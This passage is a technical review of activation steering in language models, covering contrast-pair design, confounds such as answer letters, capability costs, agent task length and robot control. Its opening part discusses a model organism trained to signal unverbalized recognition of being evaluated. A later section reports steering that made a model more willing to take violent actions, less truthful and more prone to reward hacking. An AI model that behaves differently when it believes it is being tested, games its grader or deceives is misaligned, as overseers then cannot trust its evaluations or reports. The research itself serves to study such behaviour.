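A definite state is still a poor counterpart if it can be true at the same time as the concept. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found this problem with "deployed" as the alternative to "being tested". A model organism is a model that researchers train to have some property so that they can study it. They used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B that puts a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises an evaluation. They trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that does this. Further training then removed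 most talk of evaluation from its written reasoning but kept the sign. They can therefore use the sign to label recognition that the model doesn't put into words.

They then added one sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One version stated that an enterprise customer was using the model in deployment, and another read "You are not currently being evaluated." They also tried a steering vector that pointed from evaluation toward deployment. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the sign.

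| Prompts | No added sentence | "Deployed" | "Not being evaluated" | Vector toward deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Donnelly and colleagues explain that "deployed" had a weak effect because being deployed and being evaluated aren't mutually exclusive. A customer can test a product after buying it, and an exam question looks like an exam question wherever it appears. "Not being evaluated" describes only an absence, which makes it a worse counterpart by the previous test, but it worked better here because it directly contradicts the concept.

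This comparison concerns sentences in a prompt. The advantage did not appear when the researchers turned similar sentences into vectors. On 200 questions, the unsteered model used the sign 98.2 percent of the time. A vector from sixteen pairs such as "real user" and "AI evaluator" lowered the rate to 76.0 percent. A vector from the single pair "not currently being evaluated" and "currently undergoing capability evaluation" lowered it to 80.5 percent, and a vector from another single pair, which contrasted an ordinary conversation with a simulated one, lowered it to 84.0 percent. With only 200 questions, the differences between the vectors could be noise, and sixteen pairs have an advantage over one regardless of wording.

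There is also a plausible reason why overlap hurts a vector less than a sentence. The sentence "you are deployed" only adds something, while a vector from "test" to "deployed" also subtracts the "test" component, so it can succeed even when the two states are compatible. Overlap still weakens the vector if it gets into the recordings. If the model treats a third of the "deployed" prompts as tests, their mean lies a third of the way back toward the test mean along the "test" direction, and the vector loses a third of its "test" component. This is a realistic worry because the organism marked 15 percent of genuine user conversations as evaluations.

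### Everything else must match

Averaging over many pairs removes differences that vary from one pair to the next. It does nothing about differences that are the same in every pair. If dᵢ is the difference in activations for pair i, c the part due to the concept, b a difference that all pairs share by accident, and eᵢ everything else, then

dᵢ = c + b + eᵢ, so that the average approaches c + b

Collecting more pairs does not remove b from the vector. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual sources of b: length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. If the polite examples in a dataset are all longer than the rude ones, a politeness vector built from that dataset also encodes length.

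Their remedy is to build the pairs automatically in the form of a word game. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", one prompt asks the model to guess a word from the clues money, finance, teller and account, and the other from money, finance, bonds and reserve. The first two clues fit both words and hold the topic still. The last two differ, and should be all that survives the subtraction. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes 500 such pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters then reduce them to about 130:

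1. A lexical filter rejects lists that contain the answer, a near-synonym or an empty word such as "thing", and pairs whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o checks each pair again, for instance for whether the shared clues really fit both words.
3. A linear classifier has to tell the two kinds of list apart from the model's own activations. Its score (the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) must be at least 0.70.
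4. The last filter merges near-duplicates.

Wang and colleagues applied the same method to refusal and honesty in Llama-3.1-8B and compared the resulting vectors with ones from the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues. A judge scored from 0 to 2 how clearly each answer showed the target behaviour. On harmful requests, the new refusal vector scored 1.66 and the multiple-choice one 1.36. On harmless requests, where refusing is a mistake, the new vector scored 0.28 and the multiple-choice one 0.58, against 0.08 without steering. Honesty followed the same pattern. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the cleaner, filtered pairs, because the new vectors also averaged over three starting behaviours for each target.

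Answer format is a particular concern because multiple-choice pairs are so common. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. When they recorded activations, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector from "taboo" to "expected" was also a vector from A to C. To separate the concept from the letter, they kept the vector fixed and changed only what the letters meant in the test questions.

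They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the target option relative to the starting option, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. With the original letters, the average rise was 4.63 across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the letters were reassigned in five different ways, the options with the old letters still gained between 3.00 and 4.13, while the change for the options with the right meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. If the evaluation had used only the original letters, steering would have appeared very effective at teaching the models about social norms.

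Most of this letter effect came from the part of the vector along the directions in which changing the activation most affected the models' preference among the letters. Gao and colleagues found that this part made up 15 percent of the vector's squared length and, used alone, kept 96 percent of the effect. Removing it did not make the rest of the vector follow the meaning any better, so the vector may have held little usable information about norms. Recording activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, reduced the letter effect from 0.218 to 0.004 on a scale of probabilities.

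Letters don't always matter more than meaning. In a second test, which also varied the order of the options and the symbols used to label them, Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more than letters, while the other three models did the reverse. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels everyday actions as bad, OK or good, meaning mattered more under all five reassignments. Layer depth may explain part of the contrast with NormBank. The researchers steered middle layers for Social Chemistry 101 and layers three quarters of the way through the network for NormBank, and in their tests letters mattered more only past the halfway point.

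### More than two alternatives

A person who isn't happy may be sad, angry, afraid or bored. If an operator wants to suppress "happy" and picks "sad" as the counterpart, the choice is arbitrary, but it changes the steering direction. If three concepts are equally far from one another, the directions from one to the other two are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is only 0.5 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle).

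The vectors toward a real concept can differ even more. Wang and colleagues built five vectors toward "bank", starting from "treasury", "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund". The similarities between them were mostly 0.3 to 0.4, as they were for two other target words. The vector from "treasury" reliably turned "treasury" into "bank", but where the model would have written "lender" or "branch", it produced some other neighbouring word instead. Averaging the five vectors raised the judge's score from 0.66 to 0.79 on sentences that call for one of the starting words. The average scored a moderate 0.59 on related words that were not used to build it.

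This solves the problem of many starting points with one destination. Suppression usually has one starting point and many possible destinations. One response is to measure the concept against all the alternatives together. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called contrastive covariance steering. The paper aims to remove confounds and does not make the argument about arbitrary opposites, but its method suits both purposes.

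It starts from the grand mean, μ_G, which is the average of the means of all the concepts in the dataset, and takes the displacement of the target concept's mean from it:

δ = μ_target − μ_G

Next it looks for directions in which the target's activations are large and those of the other concepts are small. For each concept, a matrix S records the average product of every pair of entries after subtraction of the grand mean. The method compares the target's matrix with the average of the others:

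A = S_target − r · average(S_other)

r sets how heavily the method penalises what the other concepts share. The leading eigenvectors of A are the directions along which the target concept varies a lot and the other concepts vary little. The steering vector is the part of δ that lies along these directions.

To test whether this removes confounds, Xenos and colleagues introduced one by rebuilding the training data for ten concepts so that about 90 percent of the examples came from a single group of topics. The plain displacement δ then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its steering score fell by 46 percent, from 0.565 to 0.306. After the projection, the similarity was 0.07 and the score was 0.543. Replacing a single reference with the grand mean therefore does not protect against a confound when the target's own examples share a topic, though it does help on ordinary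 data. On AxBench, a benchmark of varied concepts, the full method beat the difference of means by 0.36 to 0.47 points on a scale from 0 to 2, and the projection contributed 0.17 to 0.19 of that on top of the grand mean. Five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit.

Subtracting δ to suppress a concept moves an activation toward the grand mean, the average of all the alternatives. That average, such as a mixture of slight sadness, anger and boredom, may not match any state the model normally represents. Xenos and colleagues report results for adding concepts, so it remains unclear how well their vectors suppress them.

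### Automated against human grading

In a September 2026 experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one said that a script would check the answer and the other said that a person would read and rate it. The steering vector was the average difference in activations between the two versions, and the researchers added it at every token in layer 36. Steering toward the script made the model more willing to take violent actions in fictional scenarios, more Machiavellian in personality tests and less truthful. Steering toward the human reader mostly had the opposite effects. The researchers call this an early update and aren't sure how to interpret the results.

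The pair looks well chosen, since both ends are definite and a grader is usually either a script or a person. But the example they published varied two things at once. The script checked whether the answer was correct, while the person judged its overall quality. Another researcher repeated the experiment on 48 tasks with all four combinations of machine or human (M or H) and correctness or quality (C or Q). The original vector then splits exactly into two:

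MC − HQ = ½[(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] + ½[(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]

The first half changes only the grader, and the second changes only the criterion. Their cosine similarities with the original vector were 0.66 and 0.76, so both were substantial parts of it. The researcher removed their shared component and steered with each half separately. Reward hacking, measured as the gap between an answer's score under the stated grading rule and its general quality, depended mainly on the grader. The gap was 8 when steering toward the human and 30 toward the machine, compared with 11 and 16 for the two ends of the criterion. In a scenario where the model could cause a man's death, both halves mattered. A vector built by contrasting humans with machines, without reference to grading, also had a similarity of 0.54 with the original, so part of the effect may come from a general robotic character.

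The first group also built a separate vector for each end, using prompts with no statement about grading as the reference. The two vectors had similar lengths and a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so about 90 percent of the squared length of each lies along their average, which presumably represents the presence of any grader. The paired difference cancels this shared part. With a neutral reference, pushing away from "a human will grade this" would mostly have pushed the model away from the idea of being graded by anyone.

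These separate vectors also helped to test whether the bad behaviour came from moving away from the human grader or toward the automated one. If moving away from the human grader caused it, then steering from "human grader" toward "no statement" should have produced it too. It didn't in the scenarios with violence and corporate espionage, which suggests that moving toward the automated grader was the cause. The results were less clear in a set of text adventure games. The push may also have been too weak to produce the behaviour, because at equal length the neutral-reference vector contains only about a third as much of the human-to-automated direction as the paired vector does. That explanation is less likely, though, because the same vector did reduce misbehaviour when the researchers pointed it toward the human grader.

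They also read both vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates a direction into words. The automated end of the paired vector gave terms from programming and robotics, and the human end gave words such as "thoughtful" and "warmly". The end of the neutral-reference vector away from the human grader gave common Chinese tokens with no evident theme, so the lens found no content for "not a human grader", much as one would expect for "not weddings".

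### Do the pairs agree with one another?

If a concept really has a direction, each pair should point roughly the same way. A researcher can check this by averaging the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector:

agreement = (1/N) · Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested this on 36 two-option datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat. Higher agreement and better separation both predicted more reliable steering. Separation is the distance between positive and negative activations along the vector, relative to their spread. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved between 29 and 43 percent of test items in the wrong direction, depending on the style of prompt used to create the vector. On the six least steerable datasets, the share was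 around half.

Rewording the pairs didn't help much. Vectors from seven prompt styles pointed in noticeably different directions, but they performed similarly and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Reliability thus seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the phrasing of the examples. The word-game vectors fit this pattern. With Llama-3.1-8B, concrete words such as "bank" and "clinic" scored above 1.6 out of 2, while "ambiguity" and "luck", whose clue lists were harder to separate in the activations, scored just under 1.

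High agreement still doesn't prove that a pair is sound. It shows that the pairs have something in common, which may be the concept, the letter or the topic. In the NormBank recordings, the letter A always meant taboo, and a constant like that makes the differences more alike.

### Checking a pair, and working without one

The easiest check, which needs no vectors, is to put the counterpart into the system prompt, then the plain negation of the concept, and compare what the model does. If the negation works and the counterpart doesn't, as with "deployed", the concept and its counterpart probably overlap. Reading a few dozen of the recorded prompts will reveal differences in length, topic and format, and a four-way design like the one for grading can separate two factors that the wording has combined.

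After building the vector, the operator should measure agreement and separation on held-out pairs. The operator can also build a vector for each end against a neutral reference to see how much the two ends share and which of them changes behaviour. If the pairs use answer letters, the operator should change what each letter stands for between recording and testing. Free-form answers need a separate check. When Gao and colleagues retested vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues on two Llama 2 models, the refusal vector produced a large gain on two-option questions and none in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score and clearly increased sycophancy in free text.

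Some concepts will fail these checks because they have no counterpart. The operator then has to push away, but can still choose where the activation ends up. Ablating to the mean of ordinary prompts is a better default than ablating to zero, and turning down an SAE feature is another option if the dictionary has one for the concept. When several replacements are acceptable, the grand mean avoids an arbitrary choice among them, though it may not correspond to anything. Sometimes the operator can narrow the concept until it does have a counterpart. "Weddings" has none, but in a story about a wedding reception, "birthday party" could replace it, and the operator could specify in advance how details such as the cake should be handled.

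## How much does steering cost on tests of knowledge, reasoning and writing?

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how much steering harms a model's performance across many concepts. The researchers picked 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, and added each feature's direction to the activations at nine strengths from −20 to 20. At each strength, they tested the model on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Accuracy changed little between −5 and 5. Outside that range it fell sharply, and steering sometimes made the model unusable. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for all 29 features.

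Steering inside this "sweet spot" still had strong effects. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percent. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, whereas steering with a feature for immigration changed that share by only 3.9 percent. Steering with a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias increased the model's measured age bias. MMLU and PubMedQA don't measure these changes, so a model can keep its scores on both while its answers shift on subjects the operator didn't intend to affect.

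An operator using a different model or vector has to find the range again, because a factor of 5 on one dictionary's features has no fixed relation to a strength of 5 on another vector.

### Setting a limit before choosing a strength

Raj searched for a usable strength separately for each behaviour. He built difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The search has four steps:

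1. For each behaviour, find the layer where steering moves the model's choices most, counting both directions. Capability tests play no part in this.
2. At that layer, try strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Measure accuracy on MMLU, on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and on HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a description).
3. Apply the confidence-bound rule described earlier, with a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on the loss in accuracy. Of the strengths that pass, keep the one that changes the behaviour most, or zero if no other qualifies.
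4. Fix the layer and strength, then measure behaviour and accuracy again on questions that had no influence on the choice. If a setting fails, don't look for another.

With accuracy loss limited to one point, 24 of the 56 cases had a usable nonzero steering strength. On the new questions, the change in behaviour reappeared in 23 of those 24, but accuracy stayed within the limit in only 9. With a three-point limit, 40 of 55 nonzero settings met both conditions, as did 43 of 56 with a five-point limit.

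Chance explains some of these failures. Suppose steering changes 5 percent of the answers on a test of 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower confidence bound on the change is typically about 1.1 points below zero, so this harmless setting would break a one-point limit more often than not. If it passed during selection, it could easily fail on the new questions. Tests would need to be much larger than these before failing a one-point limit would be good evidence that steering harmed the model.

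Steering within these limits can still change behaviour moderately. Over the 109 distinct nonzero settings that Raj selected under the three limits, steering moved the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average. A shift of that size would move the probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.50 to about 0.62 or 0.38. The average shift was about twice as large in Llama 2 and Mistral (0.17 and 0.16) as in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 (0.09 and 0.08). These averages exclude the cases in which the chosen strength was zero, which were the majority under the one-point limit.

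In free-form answers, the settings chosen under the three-point limit worked well for sycophancy. A judge scored it at 2.29 out of 4 without steering, 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Refusal was harder to control. Its score fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when steered down, but it also fell slightly, to 2.51, when steered up.

Outside the three protected tests, steering raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, by 6.6 percent on average, in addition to causing the GSM8K loss described earlier. The rise in perplexity closely followed the relative strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The GSM8K figure is less precise because Raj used only 64 problems, so each one is worth 1.6 points.

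### The same effect at different prices

For each method, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, chose the strength that gave the most control over behaviour on calibration data, and only then measured its effect on capability. They tested eight behaviours and four kinds of vector. The first was the ordinary difference of means. The second was the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA), and the third was a close variant that used deeper layers. The fourth, inference-time intervention (ITI), takes its direction from a linear classifier trained to separate positive from negative activations.

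For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, the difference of means and ITI were equally effective, both raising the average probability of the target answer from 0.65 to 0.77. Average accuracy on four capability tests rose by 1.5 points with the difference of means but fell by 11.3 points with ITI. The PCA vector was worse than either. It lowered the target probability, which steering was meant to raise, to 0.60 for refusal and from 0.59 to 0.36 for hallucination. Averaged over all eight behaviours, it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 14 points.

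Steering that barely lowers multiple-choice accuracy may lower it more when the model has to write out its reasoning. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, asked two Llama models to reason in writing before answering 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. They steered with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes the desired behaviour in plain English, and the tool writes contrasting examples, finds SAE features that distinguish them and sets a value for each. The 14 requested behaviours ranged from "concise and direct" to "misleading and ambiguous".

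The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without steering. The figures from Ding and colleagues are averages over eight behaviours. RACE is a reading-comprehension test.

| Study | Model | Method | Strength | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | Difference of means | 1 | MMLU / RACE | +0.1 / −0.3 |
| | | ITI | 20 | MMLU / RACE | −5.3 / −9.6 |
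| | | PCA | 20 | MMLU / RACE | −14.4 / −20.4 |
| | Llama 2 13B Chat | Difference of means | 1 | MMLU / RACE | +2.4 / −0.4 |
| | | ITI | 20 | MMLU / RACE | +1.4 / −3.0 |
| | | PCA | 20 | MMLU / RACE | +0.4 / −4.1 |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | Set by the tool | MMLU with written reasoning | −17.8 (64.1 to 46.3) |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | Set by the tool | MMLU with written reasoning | −12.1 (85.5 to 73.4) |
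| Raj | Four models, 7B to 8B | Difference of means | Largest effect within a 3-point limit | GSM8K | −10.2 |

The PCA and difference-of-means vectors differ in length, so a strength of 20 for PCA isn't twenty times as strong as a strength of 1 for the difference of means. Small differences in the upper rows also deserve little weight. The figures there are all multiples of 1/800, which fits about 100 questions per test and eight behaviours, so a gain of 2.4 points may well be noise.

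Larger models usually lost less. On questions with four answer options, where guessing scores 25 percent, Llama 3.1 8B started 39 points above chance and kept 21 of them under Auto Steer, while the 70B model started 60 points above and kept 48. A judge's average coherence score for their writing fell from 4.57 to 2.24 out of 5 in the 8B model, but only from 4.95 to 3.89 in the 70B model. However, the two models come from different Llama releases, and the tool may have found better features in one than in the other. Size made no such difference in the two Gemma 2 models that Yang and colleagues tested. The best-performing method they compared caused an average loss of 11 percent of each measure's range in the 2B model and 12 percent in the 9B model, and it changed behaviour slightly more in the 9B model.

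### When the prompt changes

An operator sets the steering strength once but cannot control what users type, so Ding and colleagues kept each setting fixed and changed the prompts. For example, they assigned the model a role, relabelled the options from A and B to 1 and 2, or encoded the question in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits.

Each method then had to pass three gates, with thresholds that were the same for all methods:

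- **Control:** with ordinary prompts, the target answer must have an average probability of at least 0.70, at least 0.15 above the unsteered model. Accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and the effect must not vary much between questions.
- **Capability:** average accuracy on the capability tests must not fall by more than two points.
- **Robustness:** under the worst of the changed prompts, the target answer must keep at least 80 percent of its average probability.

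The refusal results cover two methods, difference of means and ITI, on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate. On every model, difference of means passed the capability gate and ITI failed it. Only difference of means on Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate.

The robustness verdicts are harsher than the evidence supports. Assigning a role changed the average probability of the target answer by between −0.05 and +0.13, and relabelling the options changed it by between −0.05 and +0.04. Base64 caused the failures. On encoded questions, all eight probabilities fell to between 0.46 and 0.51, about chance for two options. The models probably couldn't read the questions, in which case steering couldn't favor the target answer. Gemma 7B passed because its probability started at only 0.58, so a fall to 0.48 still left 83 percent of the original value. Llama 2 7B fell from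 0.77 to 0.51 and failed. Testing the unsteered models on the same encoded questions would show how much of the fall was due to steering.

The hallucination results are better evidence of fragility. In Llama 2 7B, the difference of means raised the target probability by 0.19, but assigning a role reduced that gain by 0.11. ITI raised the probability by 0.24, and the same change reduced that gain by 0.15. Ding and colleagues applied the capability gate only with ordinary prompts, so a method could pass all three gates and still do more damage when users phrase their requests differently.

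### Which strengths and behaviours cost most

The average coherence scores cited earlier, 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, come from *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025; also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*). Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviours, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100. The steering score is an average over all trials, at strengths from 1 to 20, rather than the result at any one strength.

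Over that sweep, the behaviour grew at low strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then faded as the text broke down, so a stronger push does not always give more of it. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. An average that includes such settings overstates the loss for an operator who chooses the strength carefully. Relevance fell more than coherence, averaging 44.0 under steering against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The steered model often performed the behaviour instead of answering the question.

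Steering worked worst for imitating public figures. It scored 51.4 for how well the model expressed the target, compared with 89.1 when the same model was prompted, and writing quality declined early in the sweep. The study's results for other behaviours conflict. In the sweep, stock characters such as pirates reached some of the highest peaks and personality traits peaked lower, but in the comparison with prompting, personality traits scored 90.8 and stock characters 67.1. Bas and Novak argue that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply facts, such as what Marie Curie discovered. This fits the poor results for public figures, although the study tested only one layer of one model.

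Sprejer and colleagues found that accuracy also differed widely between behaviours. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to be "educational and accessible" cut its MMLU accuracy from 66.1 to 24.7 percent, which is no better than guessing. They counted missing answers as wrong, though, so the model may have done better than chance when it did answer. Accuracy fell to 32.2 percent for humour and 33.3 percent for emotion, but was still about 61 percent for concise, diplomatic and persuasive answers. In the 70B model, steering toward "motivational" answers reduced accuracy the most, to 36.3 percent.

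Many of the requests that barely hurt performance asked for something the model already did. Without any steering, its answers to exam questions scored 4.9 out of 5 for professionalism and about 1 for humour. The harm may therefore depend more on how far steering has to move the model from its usual behaviour than on the concept itself. Auto Steer also picks new features for each request, so a bad result could come from a poor choice of features.

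Weak steering is sometimes harmless or even useful. Yang and colleagues found that steering at some low strengths improved scores on tests unrelated to the target concept. When they reversed the vector, the gains disappeared or became losses, which suggests that the concept contributed to the gains.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

An operator who can write a system prompt or fine-tune the model may not need steering at all. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared these options on 500 concepts at a time in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The models answered everyday instructions while each method tried to bring in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the benchmark combined the three as a harmonic mean:

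score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any part is zero. A fluent answer that is all about the bridge and ignores the question gets 0, whereas a plain average would give it 1.33. Wu and colleagues chose each method's steering strength on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, was the only steering method that came close. It learns its direction by training on example answers that contain the concept. SAE features did worse than a simple difference of means.

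Yang and colleagues kept AxBench's judging scheme, added newer methods, and tested for losses in knowledge, mathematics, safety and social bias. One of the newer methods, A-PSR, now beats prompting on AxBench's own score. It learns a direction at every layer and a gate that varies the strength from token to token. On the wider set of tests, though, it shares the drawback described earlier, a larger average loss than prompting. The mathematics problems come from the easiest level of their benchmark, so they test reasoning only lightly.

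The next table shows part of the comparison for Gemma 2 2B, on 50 concepts (13 for full fine-tuning). All figures are changes from the unsteered model's scores, on scales from 0 to 2. The last two columns are averages over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

| Method and strength | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, other languages |
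|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| A-PSR, 2 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1, 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means, 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Fine-tuning also makes answers less relevant. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lost almost three times as much relevance as the written prompt for a slightly larger gain. A-PSR produced more of the concept than full fine-tuning and lost less relevance, though the two results cover different numbers of concepts.

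The difference of means performed badly in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, although it did almost no damage in those of Ding and colleagues. Ding and colleagues had models choose between two listed answers, while Yang and colleagues had them write whole responses about arbitrary concepts. The models and layers also differed, but the contrast fits the earlier evidence that damage to writing can go undetected in exams. In other languages, the difference of means had the same effect, but its losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled.

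Prompting also appeared to do little harm to performance in the study by Sprejer and colleagues, but partly because it changed behaviour so little. Accuracy was slightly higher with the prompt than without it in both models. The average behaviour score rose only from 2.78 to 2.98 in the 8B model and from 3.09 to 3.11 in the 70B model, whereas Auto Steer reached 3.34 and 3.57. In the 8B model, combining the two was better than steering alone on every measure, with a behaviour score of 3.86 and accuracy of 52.9 percent. In the 70B model, the combination harmed performance less than steering alone but also changed behaviour less.

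### Failures on single prompts

Few individual answers resemble these averages. Under Auto Steer, behaviour scores clustered at 1 and 5, so steering usually either worked completely or did nothing. Coherence scores in the 8B model ranged from 1 to 5. Answers that scored near 1 for coherence were right 30 to 35 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 90 percent for those that scored 5.

The 70B model's loss of 12 points could therefore mean that every answer became slightly less reliable, or that one answer in five became a pure guess while the rest stayed as good as before. Users would find the occasional guesses harder to tolerate, particularly if the bad answers were fluent enough to go unnoticed.

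Averaging over settings can also hide a failure. In Raj's free-form test, the 12 sets with an unfinished answer were only 4 percent of the total, but they all came from Llama 3.1. Seven came from the 24 prompts where he steered the model away from refusal, so it failed to finish on 29 percent of them. The other five came from the 24 prompts where he steered it toward hallucination. Raj removed all 12 sets before the judge graded the answers, so the average scores leave these failures out.

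## What does steering do to a model's ability to finish tasks?

Most of the tests so far score one answer at a time. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions and reads their results, has to get many steps right before it finishes a task, so small losses compound, as in the earlier 20-step example. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake is fatal, then

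share of tasks finished = pⁿ

An agent that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time finishes about 61 percent of its 50-step tasks, but only about 22 percent if its success rate per step drops to 97 percent. That two-point drop would stay within Raj's three-point limit.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the equation round to find the task length H at which a model succeeds with probability s:

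H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance (s = 0.5) of finishing a task of about 69 steps, which is its H. At 97 percent accuracy, H falls to about 23. When accuracy is this high, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so tripling the error rate cuts H to about a third.

### When steps are not independent

Sinha and colleagues show that the formula can be too optimistic. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then asked for a running total as words arrived. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, but the best model in their main comparison, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation grew. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when the researchers had planted wrong totals in the history than when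 the history was correct. Models that reason before answering mostly did not show this effect. In models that don't reason first, one extra error caused by steering could lead to several more.

The formula can also underestimate how many tasks the agent finishes when steering harms some tasks more than others. If accuracy per step is 99 percent on half the tasks and 95 percent on the other half, the average is 97 percent, but the agent finishes about 34 percent of the tasks instead of the 22 percent the formula gives.

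Agents also repair mistakes. If 3 percent of steps go wrong and the agent fixes two thirds of those errors, only 1 percent of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the agent again finishes 61 percent of its tasks. If steering stopped the agent from checking its work, it would finish only 22 percent, even though its first attempt at each step would be as accurate as before.

A steered model may fail to finish a task because it cannot do the work, has lost track of the task, or has declined to do it.

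### Robots under a fixed push

Some of the clearest measurements of task completion come from robot control. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered one such model, the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA, to move the robot's arm higher or faster. They chose ten neurons whose output directions correspond to words such as "up", "left" and "forward". Their fixed steering method sets all ten neurons to the same value at every time step.

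Their alternative, CTRL-STEER, adjusts the strength as the robot moves. One version uses a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the latest change in error:

error = target − current height or speed

strength = 4 · error + 0.5 · (sum of errors so far) + 1 · (change in error)

The target is twice the starting height or a speed of 30 centimetres per second. The steering strength is limited to between 0 and 20. A second version learns its strengths by reinforcement learning, with rewards for height or speed and for finishing the task.

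The table gives success rates in percent on two sets of simulated tasks. The LIBERO figures are averages over four groups of tasks.

| Steering | LIBERO, height | LIBERO, speed | BridgeData, speed | Average speed on BridgeData (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 71.4 | 40.0 | 16.9 |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3 | 57.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4 | 1.8 | 14.9 | 25.2 |
| PID feedback | 71.0 | 72.5 | 45.8 | 18.9 |
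| Learned feedback | 73.9 | 76.1 | 48.9 | 21.4 |

On LIBERO, feedback kept success near the unsteered level but barely changed the movement. In every group of tasks, average height stayed within 3 centimetres of the unsteered arm's, and average speed within about half a centimetre per second. The strongest fixed push didn't reliably enforce the concept either. It lowered average height in all four groups and made most of the tasks fail. These results therefore can't show that feedback achieves the same steering as a strong push without reducing success.

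The BridgeData speeds are better evidence. There the fixed push did make the arm faster, but the arm succeeded less than half as often. With learned feedback, the arm gained a little over half as much speed and succeeded more often. Training may partly explain that improvement in success, since Babu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task and rewarded it for finishing.

They also steered height in a second robot model, X-VLA. The fixed push roughly quadrupled a measure that sums height above a threshold over time, but it also cut success from 59 to 25 percent. Learned feedback raised the measure about two and a half times and kept success at 60 percent. But average height fell slightly in both cases. A robot that fails and hovers until time runs out also scores well on this measure, so longer runs may explain part of the apparent steering.

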